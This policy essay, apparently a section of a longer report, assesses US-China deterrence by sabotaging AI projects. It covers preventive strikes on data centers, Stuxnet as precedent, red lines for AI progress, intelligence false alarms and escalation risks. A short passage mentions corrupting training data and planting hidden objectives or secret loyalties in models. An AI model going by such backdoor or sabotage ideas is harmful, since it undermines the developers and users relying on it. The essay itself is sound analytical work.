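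The conventional military advantages of AGI are also in doubt. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's international affairs center, gives reasons to think that first-mover advantages are smaller than they look. Competition forces armies to adapt quickly, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. AGI would also face the obstacles that already make it difficult to defeat a great power decisively. The MAIM argument requires a machine that beats humans in every strategically important domain, as Delaney puts it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. An AI that proves theorems and writes most of its own code may still be no help in finding a submarine.

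Governments might still overestimate AI. Karl Mueller and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, warn that a state could strike first simply because it believes a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. Fearon's reasoning will therefore reduce the danger only if leaders in Washington and Beijing find it convincing, and remain convinced when an intelligence agency reports that the other side has made a breakthrough.

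The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Brundage thinks haste leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a quick, open race could be safer. Both could be right about the risk they describe, because the total risk depends on how high it is each year and how many years it lasts. To use invented numbers, a 2% chance of attack each year for ten years adds up to about 18%, which is higher than a 10% chance in a single year of racing. But Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and a government that fears sabotage has good reasons to hide its progress.

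### Does Beijing see a race?

The four variables describe what leaders believe, so the chance of a Chinese attack depends heavily on how China's leaders think about AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS found evidence for each of four interpretations of Chinese policy and describes the result as a "messy and still-developing mix". CNAS also leaves open the possibility that AGI will never become China's main goal in AI.

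The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 supports this reading. It is mostly about adoption, and aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. In a June 2026 discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, analysts at the Brookings Institution also treat the two countries as pursuing different strategies. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI.

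A leadership that values AI mainly for factories, hospitals and offices is unlikely for now to risk war over an American laboratory. It also has little reason to make the threats that MAIM depends on.

This evidence is limited because public plans show what Beijing wants officials and companies to do, and its leaders may discuss AGI quite differently in private. A government preparing to sabotage foreign data centers would not announce it in an industrial plan. Opinion in Beijing could also change quickly if American AI produced a military surprise.

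### American plans to stop a Chinese AGI

The clearest public discussion of a preventive attack comes from the United States, the country that is ahead in AI. It is the August 2026 CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program.

Stokes divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both states pursue AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. According to MAIM, an attack would come in the second phase. Burdette and Demelash would worry more about the third, when the state with AGI sees the other catching up. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government that can't tell them apart might attack to prevent a monopoly when its rival already has AGI and could use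 it to retaliate.

The study's summary makes only one recommendation on intervention, the exercise described earlier, and does not mention military strikes. It also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and that it open diplomatic channels with China on AI.

Press accounts instead emphasized military strikes. The blog *Quick Luddite Notes* reproduces the opening of a South China Morning Post article headlined "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". According to the Post, Stokes wrote that China could make a surprise breakthrough despite the American lead, perhaps through its strength in robotics. In that case, he wrote, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had AGI. At an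 online event in September, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Agencies would also have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk that strikes would start a general war.

An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, went further, with the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Stokes reportedly argues that the government should study whether and how to strike under particular conditions, which falls well short of proposing a strike. Officials in Beijing may not care much about the distinction, because plans to bomb China's data centers would look threatening there even if the planners saw them as a last resort.

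William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told the Post that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might use them, and warned that this could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He is right that the evidence would be thin, because a preventive attack always rests on a guess about the future. Stokes could answer that this is why agencies should work out beforehand what evidence would be good enough, since an unprepared president might decide on worse evidence. Stokes's alternative, theft, would also be much less dangerous than a strike. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. However, Stokes acknowledges that for decades American intelligence has not been set up to collect technological secrets.

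On present evidence, the United States seems more likely than China to launch an open preventive attack. It has the stronger military, it has bombed another country's nuclear program twice in two years, and its strategists take AGI more seriously than China's leaders appear to. But it has no reason to attack for now, because it is about seven months ahead and can protect its lead with export controls and faster research. It would probably consider force only if China unexpectedly caught up. The difference in intentions may be smaller than it looks, since American strategists debate these questions in public and their Chinese counterparts mostly do not.

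### How officials might reason in a crisis

RAND has used simulations to study how such a decision might go. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which the United States learns that its rival is sprinting.

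The players advise the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend what to do.

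The players spent much of the discussion on whether to believe what they had heard. China's deadline implied that AGI was a year away, and the American company implied that AGI had already arrived, but they had no quick way to check either claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. They often favored investing more and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies move faster, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

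The players had all received the same intelligence but disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider actions that could undermine stability with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those more concerned about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Katzke and Futerman have the same disagreement with supporters of an AI race.

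These results fit the RAND finding that beliefs about the shift in power drive the pressure to attack. They are weaker evidence about how often an attack would follow, because the players knew that nobody would die and the scenario has no Chinese team to retaliate or offer a deal. It is also unclear whether these beliefs cause support for an attack, since people who already favor tough action against China may be quicker to believe that AGI will be decisive.

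How players defined AGI also affected their recommendations, because the definition determined how much time seemed to be left. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual decision-making procedures, during which someone would normally question the intelligence.

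## What could sabotage do to an AI project?

Hendrycks and colleagues list five kinds of action a government could take to stop a rival's AI project, from mildest to gravest: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic attacks (those that use physical force, such as bombs, drones or missiles) and broader hostilities. The milder methods are easier to deny, but their effects usually wear off sooner. If a government wants to avoid a war, the methods it is willing to use may therefore delay the project by only a few months.

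| Action | What it damages | Time to recover | Would the victim notice? | Could the attacker deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The victim's lead | Nothing to repair | Often not | Usually |
| Covert sabotage | Training runs, data, some equipment | Days to months | Perhaps, but it may look like a fault | Usually |
| Overt cyberattack | Networks and control systems, possibly at many sites | Days to months | Yes | Sometimes |
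| Kinetic attack | Buildings, chips, power and cooling | Months to more than a year | Yes | Rarely |
| Broader hostilities | Power grids, trade, military forces | Possibly years | Yes | No |

The recovery times are rough estimates, because no government has openly attacked a frontier AI project.

### What each method could damage

Espionage can erase a project's lead without damaging the project. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe a sequence that combines theft with sabotage. China would wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then secretly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies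 finished the work. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that this was a real possibility.

Covert sabotage could corrupt a model's training data or slow the machines that train it. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), making a model weaker or less reliable is easier than giving it a secret loyalty, which can require insider access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent such tampering.

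Developers can often undo this kind of damage. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. If they take three weeks to notice the sabotage, they lose about three weeks of work, plus the time needed to find the cause. Doubt about whether a model has been tampered with may last longer than the damage itself. Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have tampered with American models, and that the United States might then be afraid to use them for military purposes.

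An overt cyberattack could disable more machines at once than a covert one, because the attacker doesn't have to make the damage look like an accident. It would probably still miss many machines, because different companies run different equipment. Abecassis also expects that operators could stop an attack from spreading by simple means such as turning off the power.

A kinetic attack can disable a data center without destroying the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March 2026, the fire-suppression systems added water damage. Replacing a whole site takes a great deal of material. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center needs about 2,700 tons of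 copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel.

How quickly a country could rebuild depends on which parts it lost. The United States buys much of its power equipment from China, and China could delay shipments. China makes that equipment itself but would have more trouble replacing advanced chips. Delaney also notes that a state could hire criminals to do the physical damage, which would be easier to deny than a missile strike.

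Broader hostilities would include attacks on targets that have little to do with AI. The most extreme attack on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the United States and might set AI back by years. Even that might not be enough, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), because some data centers are shielded against it. Abecassis points out that attacks on this scale would punish a whole country for its AI project, which is no longer deterrence by denial.

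### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm is the best-documented example of covert sabotage against a strategic technology. It was meant to break centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant without revealing the attack. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11 to 12%, in late 2009 or early 2010. They could not be certain that the worm was responsible, because this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, but the losses were unusually high.

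Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program only modestly. An institute's update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, concluded that the attack set back the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion. But Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing throughout. Some American officials put the setback at eighteen months to two years, which is hard to reconcile with that steady growth.

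Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in the summer of 2010. Within months the head of Iran's nuclear agency said publicly that "Westerners sent a virus", as The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* reports. The discovery may even have helped Iran, which had more centrifuges after the attack than before it. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarizes an argument by Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed.

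The sabotage continued and became more violent. An explosion hit Natanz in July 2020, and another in April 2021 probably took 5,000 centrifuges offline, according to J-Wire's *Natanz blast 'likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline,' though its progression is troublesome*. Iran responded to the second by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60%. Over about fifteen years, the attacks on Iran's program escalated from a worm to explosions to open air strikes. Stuxnet's limits were only part of the reason, since the 2015 nuclear agreement also collapsed in those years, but secret sabotage clearly did not make bombing unnecessary.

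A delay might do more damage to an AI project than a delay of the same length did to Natanz. Iran was not racing anyone to build a bomb, while the American lead in AI is only about seven months.

### Is sabotage easy?

The most alarming evidence comes from a year-long review by Harris and Harris, brothers who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited a data center with former special forces operators. Perrigo, in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reports their estimate that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. They also heard of a real attack on a data center component that would have closed the site for months had it succeeded.

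The brothers justifiably left the method behind the $20,000 figure out of the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI told TIME that their claims about its security appeared outdated. The brothers agree that security at the leading laboratories has improved, but say it is still not enough to keep out a hostile state.

Even if the figure is right, it applies to only one building. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that MAIM's threat is credible on a national scale. Their objection, as Mazarr later put it, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

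This is a stronger objection to a Chinese threat than to an American one. According to The Marathon Initiative's *No Sanctuary* (2023), China could once attack the American homeland only with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, but conventional strikes have become a serious concern. Delaney adds that China's longest-range missiles apparently can't deliver a conventional strike that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. China would also have much more to destroy. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would have to eliminate about 86% of America's computing power to bring the United States down to China's level.

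Only a few sites are large enough for the biggest training runs, so an attacker could stop a particular project for a while by disabling them. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the project would stay stopped, because the victim could rebuild, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many smaller sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending so much hardware would hold the victim back, and that even a delay is useful. They add that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thinks these doubts matter little while security is poor and there are few frontier data centers, but that states will eventually have to deal with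 them.

Both sides could accept that sabotage would delay a project by months, and there is little evidence that it could do more. Abecassis has seen players in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence regularly sabotage each other's projects. The sabotage slowed progress, but in what he says is a limited number of games, even missile strikes have not halted it. Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China then acts effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

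### What survives an attack

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and weights are easy to copy. Two trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* warns that verifying that no copies of a stolen model remained would be extremely difficult, and a saboteur trying to erase a model would face the same problem. Bombing the data center that trained a model would therefore accomplish little once the model's owner had a copy elsewhere.

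But a copy is much less useful without computers to run it. A recursion might need thousands of copies working at once, so destroying a large data center could still slow one down. Such attacks should become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training AI across many sites will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without large data centers.

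The researchers would also survive most attacks and remember what had worked, so they could probably redo an interrupted project faster than the first time. Delaney's list includes assassinating leading researchers, but repeated killings would be very hard to pass off as accidents, and the survivors could still share what they knew.

### Repeating the attack or going further

An attacker whose sabotage has failed or worn off can try again, use a more destructive method, or accept the rival's progress. Trying again can work for a time. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its rival attacks every four months, setting the leader back two months each time. The leader then makes two months of progress for every four its rival makes, and the rival catches up after fourteen months. If the leader does the same to its rival, both slow down and the gap stays the same.

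This plan would fail during a recursion. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, it makes as much progress in the two months it has left between attacks as it used to make in twenty. Sabotage that had been enough to close the gap would now let it widen, and only a nearly complete stop would prevent that. The victim also learns from every attack it discovers, as Iran did. A government is therefore most likely to find its covert methods inadequate when it is most afraid.

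Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in escalating gradually, because early attacks would show the rival how worried the attacking government was and give the rival a chance to back down. But an attack only works as a warning if the victim knows it was attacked and can tell by whom, which it won't if a training run seems to have failed by accident. The attacker therefore has to give up some of the secrecy that made covert sabotage seem safe.

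Better security would also push attackers toward force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would better cyberattacks replace missiles?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose expanding cyber options, which would leave a president better placed than if a missile strike were the only military option. A cyberattack can ruin a training run without killing anyone, and the victim can keep quiet about it, much as Syria did about its reactor.

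However, cyberweapons are poorly suited to deterrence. They usually depend on weaknesses that the victim hasn't found, so a government cannot show that its weapon works without helping the victim stop it. The government may also need to break into the rival's systems long before a crisis, and a rival that discovers the intrusion may think an attack has begun.

Cyberattacks could also be risky for the attacker. *AI Integrity* notes that the risk of discovery and possible retaliation already holds states back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls on the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure.

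The greater danger is that governments would attack more often. Katzke and Futerman expect this when leaders think an attack will provoke less retaliation. Suppose a government without cyberweapons would bomb its rival's data centers in 10 crises out of 100, and half of those bombings would start a war, for a total of five wars. With cyberweapons, it would attack in 40 crises but always try a cyberattack first, and half of the cyberattacks would fail. Bombing after 4 of those 20 failures would start two wars, and bombing after 12 would start six.

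The numbers are invented, but the proposal seems to depend on how often a government would accept failure. In this example, expanding cyber options would prevent wars only if the government accepted failure more than half the time. It might well do so if it expected to be only a little behind its rival, but probably not if it thought its survival was at stake.

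## How would a state know that a rival had gone too far?

A government has to decide that its rival has done something to warrant an attack before it chooses between a cyberattack and a missile. A red line is meant to establish in advance what would warrant one. For the line to deter, the rival must know where it is, the threatening state must be able to see the rival cross it, and the rival must not be able to cross it by accident. Threats can't prevent accidents, so an accidental crossing could lead to an attack that neither side wanted.

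A nuclear launch meets all these requirements. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear powers let each other keep their missiles and would retaliate only if someone fired them, which is hard to overlook. AI development has no comparably obvious event. Laboratories release a series of slightly better models and can't reliably predict what the next one will be able to do. A company could therefore accidentally build a model with a forbidden ability, and its own government might be as surprised as the rival.

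### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on earlier work by Mazarr, and used them to test MAIM.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line. A line at the start of an intelligence recursion may meet this condition, but it is about as late as a line could be. A rival that crossed it might be very close to a decisive advantage.
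2. The threatening state can monitor the line. It would have to judge from abroad how much of a laboratory's research AI was doing, which even the laboratory may find hard to measure.
3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly. Hendrycks has given thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example, but the original MAIM paper does not define the line precisely.
4. The threatening state is able to carry out its threat. Sabotage would probably delay a project by months, not end it.
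5. It is also willing to. A rival may doubt that anyone would risk retaliation by bombing a data center, although milder attacks beforehand could demonstrate resolve.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the gain. A delay is a small price for a chance at lasting dominance. A state could raise the price by threatening targets outside AI, but that would also make war more likely.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits. Leaders often avoid large risks, which helps MAIM. But a government might also let its companies race because it fears that any interference would cost it the lead.

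Abecassis thinks MAIM's main flaw is that it lacks a clear line that rivals can monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of a maiming attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a line that states can monitor, and they can't monitor it without the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets outside AI, but he expects other states to resist this kind of blackmail.

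Spies and satellites can give a state some information about a rival's AI program without the rival's permission. How much they can provide depends on what the state counts as going too far.

### What could serve as the line?

A state could draw its line at the computing power a rival uses to train a model, the number of advanced chips the rival owns, its models' results on a test of dangerous abilities, or the start of a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

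| Red line | What it would catch | What it could miss | What might cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs | Better algorithms, or a little more training of an existing model | A large run for an ordinary commercial model |
| Chip count | A buildup of computing power, well in advance | Hidden chips, and what the known chips are doing | A national cloud computing program |
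| Capability test result | The dangerous ability itself | Models that a laboratory keeps in-house, and abilities added after the test | A good general model that happens to do well |
| Start of a recursion | The activity that rivals fear most | A gradual handover of research to AI | Ordinary research with AI assistants |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes ways to locate existing AI chips and monitor them. Abecassis favors an early line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Such a line would leave rivals plenty of time to respond, although he accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Washington would probably dislike it because America has far more AI computing power than China and would reach almost any common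 limit first.

A limit on training compute would also go out of date as algorithms improved. If, as a made-up example, the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a limit that was right when two governments agreed on it would be nine times too high two years later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that other countries might have very little warning if an existing model needed only a little more training to gain a dangerous ability.

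A test of abilities would measure the danger more directly. An appendix to the MAIM paper lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wanted a better programming assistant might also build a better AI researcher. Developers can also add abilities after a test by training the model further or giving it new tools. A rival would also need to see the results, and a laboratory that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to keep high scores secret.

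*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors, or that insiders would leak the news. If the seventeen are right, a red line based on test results would miss more and more of the best models.

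Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether to draw a red line there. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Governments can check whether a model has passed a particular benchmark, but passing may mean little. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to the danger, but nobody knows quite how to measure it. Another interviewee worried that a red line might come too early and hold back useful work, or too late to be of any use. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

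A recursion may not have a clear beginning. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research today and takes over another 5% of the total every three months. It would be doing all of it after two and a half years, and no quarter would look very different from the one before. Strategists call this salami slicing, which means advancing in steps too small to justify a war. Delaney expects that the United States could expand its data centers and training runs in the same way, without giving China an obvious moment to intervene.

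The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay replied that rivals could detect a recursion. Thousands of AI systems doing research would need a lot of computing power, but a popular chatbot does too, so heavy computing use alone would not reveal a recursion.

A government could watch for several signs at once. CNAS recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. If Washington acted only when it saw that a rival had the chips, the test scores and the automated research, it would be less likely to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. But the rival could then avoid triggering a response by hiding any one of the three.

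### How much can a rival see?

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. One is that MAIM relies mainly on tracking computing power, chips and data centers, which reveal little about new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 cost much less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms.

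Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that may be too fast for governments to detect and discuss. The work is spread across at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some with several sites. He also worries that spying can itself raise tensions. A government watching for a recursion needs much the same access as one trying to steal the technology, so its rival will try to block that access and may spread false information to seem less advanced than it is.

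DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a government can misjudge a rival's progress, but weaker evidence that it could miss a superintelligence. R1 did not put China ahead, and DeepSeek published the model for anyone to examine. A secret model would be harder to find. Chinese companies tend to release their models, which gives Washington some insight into their progress. Poor security at American laboratories probably gives Beijing similar insight. Arnold thinks China has the easier task overall because its closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate.

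Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if each country can see much of the other's AI work and can sabotage it. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. That may change if training needs fewer chips, or if victims learn from each attack how to prevent the next.

The visibility a rival needs depends on a country's breakout time, which is how long the country would take to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The rival has to notice, decide and act before that time runs out. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones, and verifying this would be difficult.

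### Why most alarms could be false

Even good intelligence agencies will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival has such a project under way in 1% of months, and the agencies detect it in 90% of those months but also wrongly raise an alarm in 5% of harmless months. About 85% of their alarms would be false.

Out of 10,000 months, 100 would be dangerous and 9,900 harmless. The agencies would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms (90 of 585) would be correct. They would also miss the dangerous project in 10 of the 100 dangerous months.

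A second alarm from an independent and equally reliable source would raise the estimated chance of a dangerous project from 15% to 77%. But two agencies that rely on the same satellite photographs or the same informant are not independent, and waiting for confirmation takes time that a government may think it doesn't have.

If the government attacked after every alarm, about 15% of its attacks would be justified, or 90 for every 495 mistaken ones. This would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous project were more than 5.5 times as bad as attacking a harmless one.

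Even that figure is too favorable to attacking, because it holds only if an attack on a dangerous project always works and has no bad consequences. If every attack had equally bad consequences, whether justified or not, missing a dangerous project would have to be 6.5 times as bad. If attacks also worked only half the time, it would have to be 13 times as bad.

A government can also set how much evidence its agencies need before they raise an alarm. The table compares three standards of evidence, again over 10,000 months and with an attack after every alarm. Each mistaken attack counts as a loss of 1. The table returns to the simpler assumption that attacks on dangerous projects succeed and cause no loss.

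| Standard of evidence | Dangerous months missed | Mistaken attacks | Alarms that are right | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: detects 50%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 50 | about 50 | 50% | 550 | 10,050 |
| Medium: detects 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% | 595 | 2,495 |
| Loose: detects 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 5% | 1,990 | 2,180 |

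A government that considers a miss ten times as bad as a mistaken attack does best with the strict standard. If it considers a miss two hundred times as bad, it does best with the loose standard, even though 95% of its alarms would be false. A careful government will therefore act on weaker evidence the more it fears a rival's superintelligence relative to war.

Rehman and colleagues warned of this danger in a passage that Mazarr later quoted, calling it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia because nobody would know when the critical moment had come. Each would be threatening to start a war over evidence it couldn't interpret with confidence.

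Arnold describes how a state may attack first if it expects a rival to attack it for seeming close to superintelligence. The case for striking first seems weaker than it would be with nuclear weapons, since wrecking a rival's data centers would not destroy the missiles or hackers that threaten one's own. But it could still appeal to a government that expected to lose its AI project anyway and did not want its rival to have the only working one.

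Mazarr now thinks that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, red lines will be even harder to draw, but states will have less reason to attack, because no single month will decide who dominates the world. In the example, a miss would then do much less harm. He sees no sign so far that either government expects a sudden, decisive moment, but acknowledges that they might act rashly if they did.

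### Can a vague line still deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the start of a recursion as a useful red line, but argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague. They would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks.

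Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

These examples show that a state can deter an act without saying exactly how much of it is too much. But the acts in these examples are easy to recognize. A country notices when its power grid fails or a foreign jet enters its airspace, but it may not be able to tell whether a rival has done anything unusual in AI. Small steps also matter more in AI because each advance in automated research makes the next one easier, while a brief flight into NATO airspace brings Russia no closer to controlling it.

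The comparison with the law has a similar weakness. A court hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable, and people can learn from its earlier decisions. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would be the only judge of its rival's conduct, and it would probably decide in secret and in a hurry. Talks could give the rival a chance to explain, but they would help only if it could prove what it said.

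Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not with MAIM in particular. This is fair, because governments would misread each other's AI projects even without MAIM. But a government that has prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it can act on a false alarm more quickly, and may feel it must act to keep its threat believable. MAIM therefore has to improve the evidence enough to more than offset this greater readiness to attack. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja propose might do so, but a vague red line would not.

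The reply is strongest when a state makes a deliberate and conspicuous bid for dominance. A government that put thousands of AI researchers to work in a huge data center, and refused to explain what they were doing, would know that it was inviting sabotage even without an exact red line. The reply is much weaker for a state that has done nothing dangerous. In the example, a country that never started a dangerous project would still set off an alarm in 5% of months. If its rival attacked after every alarm, holding back would not protect it, so it would have less reason to hold back.

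## How could sabotage lead to conventional or nuclear war?

An attack on an AI project would lead to war only through further decisions, made by people with little time and incomplete information. They would have to decide whom to blame, how hard to hit back, and whether something worse was coming. A government that lost a data center to sabotage could also choose not to go to war. Syria did not retaliate after Israel bombed its reactor, and Stuxnet did not start a war with Iran.

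### Threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear powers have trouble making believable threats against each other. Few would believe a president who threatened to start a nuclear war over a data center, because the war would destroy his own country. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government threatens to do something that might lead to war through accidents, misunderstandings or subordinates' decisions that neither side fully controls.

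In the earlier example with invented numbers, the prize the two states were competing for was worth 10, and a nuclear war meant a loss of 100. Neither state would deliberately start that war to win the prize. But an air strike with a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war adds an expected loss of only 2, which a frightened government might accept. Its rival faces the same 2% risk and can end the danger by giving way. If neither gives way, each can raise the risk again, and the state willing to bear more risk wins the contest.

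There is a real chance that a crisis over sabotage could lead to war even if leaders on both sides are trying to avoid one. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid a war, and neither had ordered the shootdown or the flight into Soviet airspace.

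MAIM probably depends on this kind of threat more than its supporters acknowledge. Rehman and colleagues objected that a state has little to lose by racing if sabotage only leaves it where it would have been had it not raced. The risk of war gives it something to lose, so a government can't remove that risk entirely without weakening the threat.

### Blaming the wrong party

Suppose several power plants fail and two large data centers go offline. Investigators suspect a foreign government but need weeks to be sure, and the public wants a response within days. If leaders retaliate against the wrong country, that country will see the attack as unprovoked and have reason to strike back.

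*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with fifty players in all, some of them current or former senior officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had turned cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems against their users, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players advised the US president while nobody knew who was behind the attack.

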